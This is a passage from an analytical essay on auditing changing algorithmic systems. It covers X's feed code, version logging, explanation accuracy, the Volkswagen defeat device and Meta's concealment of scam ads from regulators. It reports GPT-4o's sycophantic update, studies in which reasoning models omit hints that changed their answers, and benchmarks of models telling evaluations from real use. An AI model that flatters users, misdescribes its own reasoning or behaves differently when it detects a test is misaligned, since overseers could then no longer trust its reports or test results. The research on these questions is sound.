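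Four of the promised updates were due by mid-May, but the notes that X (2026) published with the code list only one, dated 15 May. It was substantial and included a small trained model that outsiders could run and a module for placing advertisements. The next big release, on 13 August, was far more informative. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, it included the live ranking weights, the filters that hide posts, and the code that X uses to train and run its ranking model.

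The published weights show how quickly an old copy can mislead. Suppose the model makes these predictions about one user and one post:

| Action | Weight in August 2026 | Predicted probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |

The post scores about 0.097. A second post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of anything else scores 0.100 and ranks just above it. A reply counts 10 times as much as a like in this calculation, but in 2023 it counted 27 times as much. Someone who still used the 2023 ratio would give replies a weight of 13.5, calculate a score of about 0.182 for the first post and wrongly rank it above the second.

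Some readers misread even the current numbers at first. They concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. X explained the next day that the weights apply to predicted probabilities instead of actual counts, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like.

Antipov notes that some settings for promoting new authors in the August release depend on experiment groups, and Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes to the ranking in October. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside X could confirm that it runs the code it publishes, although Musk had promised in July to let outside reviewers check this. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, mentions only that unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, which would not show that X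 runs it.

X has disclosed more about its feed than any other large platform, but it published when it chose to. For most of the period from 2023 to 2026, the latest published code did not describe the feed that people were using.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, changed much faster, and without any published code. OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released another, which made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions.

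OpenAI explained in a post on 2 May what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Before release, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who received it in an experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

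On the evening of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Within five days, a user could have talked to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again, all under the name "GPT-4o". Anyone investigating a harmful answer from that weekend would need to know which of these had given it.

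Publishing the weights would probably not have prevented the mistake, since nobody can tell from a model's weights that it will flatter users. A description of the changes might have helped more. An outsider who knew that OpenAI had started to reward thumbs-up ratings could have guessed that the model would learn to please users, and tested for it. But OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It later admitted that it had included too little detail in its release notes, and promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

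### Tying each decision to a version

OpenAI could withdraw the update within days because it had kept the old model. This is the core of the reply to the objection from change: an organisation that changes its system can also number the versions, store a copy of each, and log which one made which decision. The lender's log entry for the refused applicant might contain:

- the time of the decision and the number of the model version
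- the settings in force, including the cut-off and her experiment group
- her details exactly as the program received them
- the score, the result and the name of anyone who reviewed it

With this entry and the stored model, a watchdog could rerun her application years later. Storing every version would cost little. At 4 bytes per weight, the lender's network of 5 million weights takes up 20 megabytes, so saving a new version every night would use about 7 gigabytes a year.

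A feed is harder to record. The 2025 version of X's program gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened the feed. If a record of each post took one kilobyte, the records for a user who opened the feed ten times a day would take up about 6 gigabytes a year, nearly as much as the lender's whole archive of models. They would also reveal a great deal about what the user read.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, offer a way to decide which records to keep. They call a process reviewable if its records let a suitable forum assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. They take the idea from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether an official reached a decision properly rather than whether it was right. For example, an official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A court can check this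 for a learned model by examining the data its makers chose and the inputs to the decision, without understanding the weights.

The records should cover four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to whoever is holding the organisation to account. They oppose recording everything, because that threatens privacy and can bury the important facts. They also warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies.

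Reviewability seems a better standard for changing systems than publishing code. OpenAI's post about GPT-4o was useful because it explained what the company had changed, what the tests had shown, who had doubts and why managers overruled them, none of which can be found in a copy of the model. But the post was voluntary, and OpenAI wrote it after a public embarrassment. Reviewability would require the company to keep such records for every update, including those that nobody complained about.

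Because the organisation writes its own log, it could leave out an experiment or name the wrong version. Cryptographic methods can make that kind of cheating detectable.

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it operates. The companies that supply and use such systems must generally keep these logs for at least six months. For credit scoring, this duty too starts only in December 2027.

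Article 12 does not expressly require each log entry to name the version. Suppliers must identify the version in their technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. If an applicant complained after a year, a regulator might find full documentation of every version of the lender's network but no surviving log showing which version refused her. Other laws may require a lender to keep its records for longer, but six months looks short for decisions that people can take years to contest.

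### Approving changes in advance

Records help people examine a change after it has happened. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can examine some changes beforehand. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model could easily do that. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

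Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its plan might allow it to release a version retrained on images from new hospitals, provided that the new version detects at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would have to apply again.

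The AI Act contains a similar idea. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the supplier defined in advance and that were part of the first assessment do not count as substantial.

Such a plan depends on the quality of its tests. The GPT-4o update passed the tests OpenAI had set, so a plan based on those tests would have allowed it. Advance approval therefore suits a device that does one narrow task with a known right answer much better than a general-purpose model, which can get worse in ways nobody thought to measure.

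### Which changes defeat disclosure

A past decision can still be examined despite retraining, manual updates and experiments if the organisation has kept versions, settings and logs. An organisation that did not keep them cannot fairly blame the technology. Continued testing is also needed when the data shift, because even a perfect archive of models would not show that the error rate had risen.

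Chance is different because the lender cannot explain from any record why the applicant was unlucky. The lender can use a log to prove that the language model refused her, and can rerun the stored model to show that it would have approved her in 70 runs out of 100, but there is nothing more to explain. The lender would instead have to justify leaving a loan partly to chance.

If the lender has overwritten Monday's weights, it can no longer disclose them. A feed also depends on other people's posts, and if some of them have since been deleted, X might be unable to reconstruct the set its program chose from unless it kept posts that its users wanted gone.

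When a system keeps changing, disclosure loses the most value as a guide to what the system will do next. Bekavac and Mayer's audit appeared in November 2026, after X had published three newer releases. A regulator could still use it as evidence of what X did in 2025, but today's users can learn much less from it about their feeds. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X publish a new version whenever the live system changes, which would shorten the delay, though an audit would still take time.

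A published limit on change can stay informative for longer than a published copy of the system. Suppose the lender retrains every night but publicly commits to a cut-off of 50 points, with 2 points added for each thousand of income and no more than 4 deducted for each month of arrears. An applicant with 4 months of arrears knows that an income of 33 thousand will be enough under any version, because it earns 66 points and the penalty is at most 16.

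## Do explanations match how the decision was made?

A lender can keep every version of its network and still send a refused applicant a letter that gives the wrong reason for the refusal. Suppose the network marked her down for her postcode, but the letter cites her 4 months of arrears. She would understand the letter and probably believe it, since arrears are an ordinary reason to refuse a loan. She would then try to pay her bills on time, when she should have disputed the use of her postcode.

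An explanation is accurate if the factors it names are the ones that affected the output. Researchers also call this faithfulness or fidelity. A full list of the network's calculations would be accurate but hard to understand. An explanation can also persuade people without being accurate. The letter about arrears does this because it fits what they expect of lenders. The case for giving reasons instead of code depends on accuracy, because an applicant gains nothing by contesting a factor that made no difference.

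American credit law already requires explanations to match how the decision was made. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes Regulation B, under which a lender's reasons for refusing credit must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the regulation, warned that a lender might break this rule by taking its reasons from an approximate model of its system, and said that a system's complexity was no excuse. The bureau's attitude to algorithms has changed with its political leadership, but the regulation itself requires accuracy.

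### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output, and anyone can read these shares directly from the lender's written rule. But to explain why the refused applicant did worse than other people, the lender has to choose whom to compare her with. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests naming the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, though it accepts other methods.

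| | Points from income | Points from arrears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (income 28, 4 months) | 56 | −12 | 44 |
| Average applicant (income 30, 1 month) | 60 | −3 | 57 |
| Average approved applicant (income 40, 1 month) | 80 | −3 | 77 |

Compared with the average applicant, she lost 4 points on income and 9 on arrears, so arrears were the main reason. Compared with the average approved applicant, she lost 24 points on income and 9 on arrears, so income was the main reason. Both explanations are accurate, and in each the points lost add up to the whole gap between her score and the group's average. But she cannot interpret either one unless the lender says which group it compared her with.

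So far the effect of each input has been separate. Suppose the lender now takes another 12 points from anyone who has both an income below 30 and at least 3 months of arrears. The applicant's score falls to 32, which is 25 points below the average applicant's. To divide up those 25 points, the lender can start from the average applicant and change one entry at a time:

- If it changes income first, income costs 4 points and arrears then cost 21.
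- If it changes arrears first, arrears cost 9 points and income then costs 16.

The extra 12 points come from the combination, and the rule doesn't assign them to either input. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages over every order in which the inputs could be added, and attributes 10 points to income and 15 to arrears. This is a reasonable convention, but another method could divide the points differently without being wrong. In a network with hundreds of inputs, many may interact in this way.

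A different problem arises when more of the same factor first lowers a score and then raises it. In the faulty formula, the lender subtracts 3 points for each month of arrears but adds 4 back for every month after the sixth. An applicant with an income of 32 and 8 months of arrears scores 64 − 24 + 8 = 48, and the lender refuses her. She scores 16 points less than someone with the same income and no arrears, so her arrears get a share of −16. Paying off a month would lower her score to 47, although she would naturally conclude from the share that it would help. Falling behind for another 2 months would raise her score to 50 and get her the loan. The share accurately describes how she compares with someone who has no arrears, but it does not show what would happen if her own arrears changed slightly.

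### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average output for a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate amount for each input, each input gets the share it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

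The theorem also needs some assumptions about the model and its data:

- The input in question can vary continuously around the applicant's value. (Inputs with many separate values would also do.)
- The baseline includes cases outside the range of values that the applicant is asking about.
- The model belongs to a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

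A slightly higher income might lead the network to raise the applicant's score or to lower it. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of telling which any better than by guessing. If their way of reading attributions is right at least 70% of the time for every network in which a higher income raises the score, it cannot be guaranteed to be right more than 30% of the time for every network in which a higher income lowers it. They could do equally well by ignoring the attribution and answering "raises" at random 70% of the time.

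A model whose only input is income shows why. A complete method has to attribute to income the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score. A developer could move that average by changing the scores only of people very unlike the applicant. Her attribution could then become +10, zero or −10, while a small change in her income would still have the same effect on her score. In the same way, a developer could build two models that give her the same attribution, even though a rise in her income would raise her score in one and lower it in the other.

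The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one about credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that consider only small changes to the case in question sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

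The theorem still leaves these methods some valid uses. If a model is linear, like the lender's original formula, all of them describe it correctly. The gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in each input, is reliable for small enough changes. SHAP's shares correctly divide up a gap, but it is a mistake to treat them as predictions of what would happen if one input changed.

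Someone who wants such a prediction can also change the input and run the model again. If one random change in ten would reveal that an input matters, 22 tries will reveal it about 90% of the time. For a case with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. A computer could run the lender's network that many times in well under a second, but an applicant with only a letter has no access to the network.

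### What one true explanation lets a person conclude

A counterfactual explanation predicts the outcome of only one changed application. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if, together with the decision, it rules out more ways the model might treat other cases than the decision alone does. They prove that SHAP, gradients and ordinary counterfactuals can all fail this test when there is no limit on the model's complexity. Collecting any finite number of explanations does not help.

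Suppose the lender truthfully tells an applicant that its network would have approved her with an income of 31. A sufficiently irregular network could still refuse her at 32, but she will probably assume that 32 would also have been enough.

The lender can fix this by adding information about the network. If it guarantees that extra income never lowers anyone's score, as a design requirement like Kroll's would, she knows that any income of 31 or more would have been enough with her other details unchanged. It would also help if the lender guaranteed that it had found the smallest possible change, because she would then know that every smaller change would have failed. Search programs usually don't guarantee this.

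These results concern what a person can conclude with certainty from tabular data. A sensible credit model is unlikely to approve someone with an income of 31 and refuse someone with an income of 32, so the applicant's assumption would probably be right. But that assumption would rest on her general knowledge of lending, so she would have learned less from the explanation than she thought.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

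A language model can explain its own answers, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read and often persuasive. Researchers test its accuracy by adding a factor whose effect on the answer they can measure, then checking whether the text mentions it.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option or a file that appeared to contain the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers treated the hint as the cause and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did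 not indicate that a model had disclosed the hint.

Lindsey and colleagues found an inaccurate explanation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another determined that it must end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Both methods give 95, so nobody could have detected the mismatch from the answer. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to do addition separately.

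Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are also often mistaken about why they decide as they do. But the addition example is evidence against treating a model's explanation of its answer as a record of its computation.

Planted hints might exaggerate the problem, because users' prompts rarely contain the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore tested models without them. One sign of inaccurate explanations is a model giving plausible arguments for contradictory answers, such as that A is larger than B and that B is larger than A. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real basis for the model's answer. Models that reason at length before answering gave more accurate explanations than other models, but their explanations were not always accurate.

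The hint experiments may make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint shows little about harder tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that models nearly always mention a hint if they need several steps of reasoning to use it. This would make written reasoning a better guide to complicated decisions than to simple ones. A loan refusal could be either, since a model might react to an applicant's nationality in a single step.

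The models in these tests are now several generations old, and their rates may not apply to current ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other experiments, both earlier and later, including some in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The accuracy of the explanations depended on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. Other researchers found that a model can seem honest about the factors it mentions but still be hard to monitor because it omits important ones. How much this happens varies sharply between model families. A lender therefore cannot rely on a rate measured for another model or task.

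A lender can measure how often its own model's explanations match how the model made its decisions. Suppose a language model approves an application in 30 runs out of 100 and gives 4 months of arrears as its reason for the refusals. The lender could remove the arrears and run the application another 100 times. If the model now approves it 85 times, the arrears clearly mattered. If the model approves it 31 times, the stated reason was probably wrong.

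### Whether these methods meet the European standard

The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so a clear but inaccurate explanation does not meet the requirement. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues had already compared explanation methods with European law on data protection, product safety, liability and the duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf. They found that each area of law requires explanations to have different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main weaknesses were inaccurate explanations and a lack of good estimates of how far to trust them.

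Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that developers designed most explanation methods in credit scoring to debug their own models. When a lender passes the results on to customers, it may comply with the law on paper while telling them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction". For instance, a lender might tell an applicant that income generally accounts for half of its model's decisions, even though her credit history decided her case.

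Górski would require lenders to justify their decisions instead. A lender would state the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, then argue from them to its decision, much as a judge does. This should appeal to defenders of reason-giving, and it would be more useful than a list of percentages.

However, a justification may not match how the decision was made. A lender whose network had marked an applicant down for her postcode could write an excellent justification based on her arrears. A judge whose written reasons differ from what actually led to the decision has at least considered those reasons, but the network may have refused the applicant before anyone at the lender had considered her case. The lender would have to show either that the stated grounds affected the network's output or that a person had decided the case afresh on those grounds.

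Even an accurate explanation may not be enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She might raise this with the lender, but it shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. Its decision about her could still be right. They prove similar limits for counterfactuals and two other common methods.

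They recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The applicant could show that her file contains a mistake and that correcting it makes the model approve her. She could produce facts that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Or she could learn how equally good models would have treated her. Suppose the lender trains ten networks that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers they start from, and all ten predict repayment about equally well. Six refuse her and four approve her. Whichever answer her data support, at least four of the networks are wrong about her. Since the lender has no reason to prefer the network it used, the chance that its decision was wrong is about 40% or more. Even an accurate explanation of that one network would not have revealed this.

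Günther and colleagues' results also raise doubts about using these methods to satisfy the AI Act. Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author, draws this conclusion in the abstract of a conference talk, *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (NeurIPS, 2026), and suggests that providers should attach to explanations a statement of what a recipient can validly infer. That seems modest and practical. A lender that sent SHAP shares would have to say whom it had compared the applicant with and warn her that the shares do not predict the effect of a change.

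### Checking an explanation by running the system again

The best defence of counterfactual explanations is that somebody can check them. If the lender says that an income of 31 would have been enough, a regulator can change the income to 31, leave everything else the same and run the network once to see whether it approves the application. With a language model that answers partly at random, the regulator would need to run it enough times to compare approval rates.

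Attributions are harder to check. A regulator with the baseline data could recalculate a SHAP share of −15, but that would only confirm that the lender had calculated it correctly. The share does not predict the result for a changed application, so no single run of the model could prove it wrong.

A regulator can check a counterfactual only if the lender has logged the decision and kept the model version that made it. The regulator also needs the power to run that version or have an independent expert run it. A supervisory authority or court already examining an explanation under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is well placed to ask for this. Górski notes that the AI Act also lets market surveillance authorities, which enforce its rules on products, obtain the source code of high-risk systems, though for a learned model they would also need the weights.

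A regulator can confirm that a counterfactual is true by running the model once, but this doesn't show that the lender chose it fairly. The regulator should also try changes the lender did not mention, such as a different address, starting with those the lender would least want to explain.

The applicant has no such option. A provider can give her a misleading explanation, and she cannot detect that from her own case alone. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations that providers can manipulate common explanation methods, and other work showing that the explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

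Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore give applicants "what-if" access, letting them run the model on a limited set of changed details. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar proposal by considering what causes wrong decisions. A counterfactual the lender picks is an inefficient way to find an error in the data or the computation, because it may concern a different input. With what-if access, an applicant who suspects a particular entry could test it directly.

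Limiting the number of tests would partly protect the lender. A dozen yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot about its simple formula, but far less about a network with hundreds of inputs. Some people would need only one test. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found an error on his COMPAS form, needed only to run the form again with the right answer.

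## Can a test be trusted when the tested party can recognise it?

A regulator who submits test applications to a lender's network learns about its real decisions only if the network and its operators treat those applications like any others. Carmakers have deliberately designed cars to behave differently during tests, and language models may also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it.

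### What a clean result proves

With 300 clean tests, the regulator could rule out only error rates above about 1%. Suppose it tests the system on 3,000 randomly chosen past applications and again finds no serious error. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even less likely. The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. At this confidence level, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests.

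This calculation is valid only if the regulator draws the tests at random from ordinary use and the lender handles them like ordinary applications.

Suppose the second condition fails. The lender makes serious errors in 1% of ordinary applications, but it recognises nine in ten of the regulator's tests and takes special care with those. Only the remaining tenth can reveal an error, so the 3,000 tests count as only 300, and the limit returns to 1%. A lender that recognised every test could wrongly refuse half its customers and still get a perfect result, and running 3 million more tests of the same kind would not help. The regulator cannot correct for this from the results, because a clean result looks the same whether the lender recognised all of the tests or none.

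### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators used to approve cars mainly on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could be clean. Researchers had measured high emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants, from diesels on European roads, but the ICCT hoped that cars built for the stricter American limits would do better.

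It gave the job to engineers at West Virginia University, who describe the project in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). On a budget of about $69,000, they drove three diesel cars around California in the spring of 2013 with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. They also tested two of the cars on the official driving schedule in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The legal limit was 0.044 grams of NOx per kilometre.

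| Car | Laboratory result (g/km) | Road result, compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | No laboratory data | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads |

The Jetta emitted 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, where its emissions were half the legal limit.

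The team's report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), makes several innocent explanations unlikely. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engineers had checked their portable instruments against the laboratory's equipment. They also measured road emissions with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx than cold ones, whereas the laboratory test included a cold start. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, the Passat averaged about six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Its equipment could evidently meet the limit outside the laboratory, at least in easy conditions.

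These measurements could not show why the results differed. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody, called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and warned that their conclusions applied only to those three. After the scandal broke, the university's news service, WVU Today, confirmed in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

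Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the Californian regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the university's report. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the device was software that detected an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The EPA's case covered about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, and the ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) gives a worldwide total of nearly 11 million.

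Official laboratory tests had missed this for years. Testing thousands more cars in the same way would have missed it too, since each would have switched on its emissions controls during the test. The university needed only two Volkswagens to detect it because it compared each car's emissions in the test with its emissions on the road.

In 1974 Volkswagen settled an American case over defeat devices for $120,000. In the diesel case, it agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies in the United States and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. On 26 May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud, as Connor (2025) reports in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and the former head of drive electronics to two years and seven months, and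 gave the other two suspended sentences. Proceedings against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, who denies responsibility, were unresolved. Volkswagen estimates that the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

### Whether the road or the test explained the gap

Driving on a road involves hills, cold weather and harder acceleration than the laboratory schedule did, so a car can pollute more there without any cheating. Many experts in Europe explained high road emissions this way. Two researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre checked whether the explanation was enough, in Degraeuwe and Weiss (2017), *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?*

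They had hours of second-by-second road measurements for seven diesel cars from different makers. From these they kept only the moments that matched the official test in speed, acceleration, engine load and air temperature, and calculated what each car would have emitted over the whole test at those rates. If demanding roads were the cause, the gap should have almost disappeared. Instead the typical excess over the laboratory result fell only from 266% to 206%. (The second figure comes from the five cars with road data at the right temperatures.)

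They then repeated the comparison with two other laboratory schedules that had not been used to approve these cars. This time, emissions on the road were only 13% higher than in the laboratory, so the cars polluted about as much in both settings when they weren't following the official schedule. Degraeuwe and Weiss thought this pointed to "defeat strategies" that the authorities should investigate, though it did not establish that each manufacturer had broken the law.

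British, French and German authorities had meanwhile driven 134 recent diesel models through the official test schedule on a road or track. Nearly all had passed in the laboratory, but on average they now emitted more than four times the limit. The manufacturers replied that the air was too cold, at about 10°C, and that their cars reduced emission controls in such weather to protect the engine. Degraeuwe and Weiss answered that Europeans drive at an average temperature of 12°C, and that the cars they had measured between 20 and 30°C also had high emissions. Meeting the limit in the cold was technically possible, since about one in six of the newer models did so.

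### Testing on the road

The European Union's main remedy was to add a road test with portable instruments. It has applied to new types of car since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2018. Traffic, weather and routes vary, so a manufacturer can no longer design a car around one fixed schedule. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times, to allow for the lower precision of portable instruments. A week after its Volkswagen notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices. Carder and colleagues proposed "surprise" laboratory schedules, or schedules that regulators replace from time to time.

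There is good evidence that the road test worked. In *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions* (2019), Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues drove three diesels approved under the new rules on their own routes, and all three met the new limit. Three cars is a small sample, but roadside sensors have since measured passing cars across Europe. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025), which uses such measurements from 2013 to 2023, reports that new diesels now emit nearly as little NOx as petrol cars. Fines and publicity presumably helped. But NOx from new diesels had long risen even as the legal limits became stricter, so lower limits alone had not been enough.

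The road test also has limitations. A drive counts only if the temperature is between −7 and 35°C, the altitude is no more than 1,300 metres and the driver doesn't accelerate too hard. When Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues drove more aggressively, they measured up to 7.5 times as much carbon monoxide, a pollutant for which the road test set no limit. A better test also doesn't fix the cars that passed the old one. The ICCT estimates that 16 million cars with suspicious NOx emissions are still in use in Europe and the UK.

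### Meta and its advertisement library

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run a public library of the advertisements on its platforms since 2018. Japanese regulators searched it for scams, such as investment frauds and fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that they would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Reuters used internal documents to report how Meta responded. Carrier Management (2025) carried the report on 31 December 2025, and Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) also contains the full text.

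Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used most often to find scams in the library. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and refer to managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. After a few months the staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then built lists of likely search terms for other countries and added the method to a "general global playbook".

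Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said Meta removed the scams from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams for users. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year, and denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

Stone is right that deleting a scam protects people. Volkswagen's cars, by contrast, went back to polluting after the test. But Meta's deletions still made the regulators' searches an unfair sample of the scams that were running. Suppose 100,000 scams are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 2,000 of them. If Meta deletes those 2,000, the regulators' count falls by 100% while the real number falls by 2%. The documents do not show how large this difference was in Japan. Stone's figure for user reports is better evidence of a real decline because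 it does not depend on the regulators' keywords, although Meta collects those reports itself.

The regulators made their test easy to recognise by repeating the same searches in a tool that Meta runs. The test was reasonable at first, but it got worse once Meta knew which searches it used.

### How well AI models tell tests from real use

Developers test language models before release by giving them questions, tasks or invented situations and recording what they do. In 2025, Needham and colleagues used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to measure how well nine leading models could tell such tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports those results and adds a newer measurement.

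Both studies give a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues ask up to five such questions about each transcript and score it by the share of "test" answers. They summarise the scores with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

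The best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among commercial models, each company's newest did best. Scores for Anthropic's models, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

If the scores for tests and for real conversations followed bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 could pick out about 54% of tests, not 89%, while mistaking 5% of real conversations for tests. If it then behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, 3,000 clean tests would support an upper limit of about 0.2% on its failure rate instead of 0.1%. That would be tolerable, but the calculation assumes that the model recognises every kind of test equally well. A model that reliably recognised tests of one dangerous scenario could pass all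 of them.

Li and colleagues found that every model they asked was more likely to judge a transcript genuine if a Claude model had written it, so part of the models' apparent skill may be a reaction to writing style. They developed a correction for this. The studies also measure only what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

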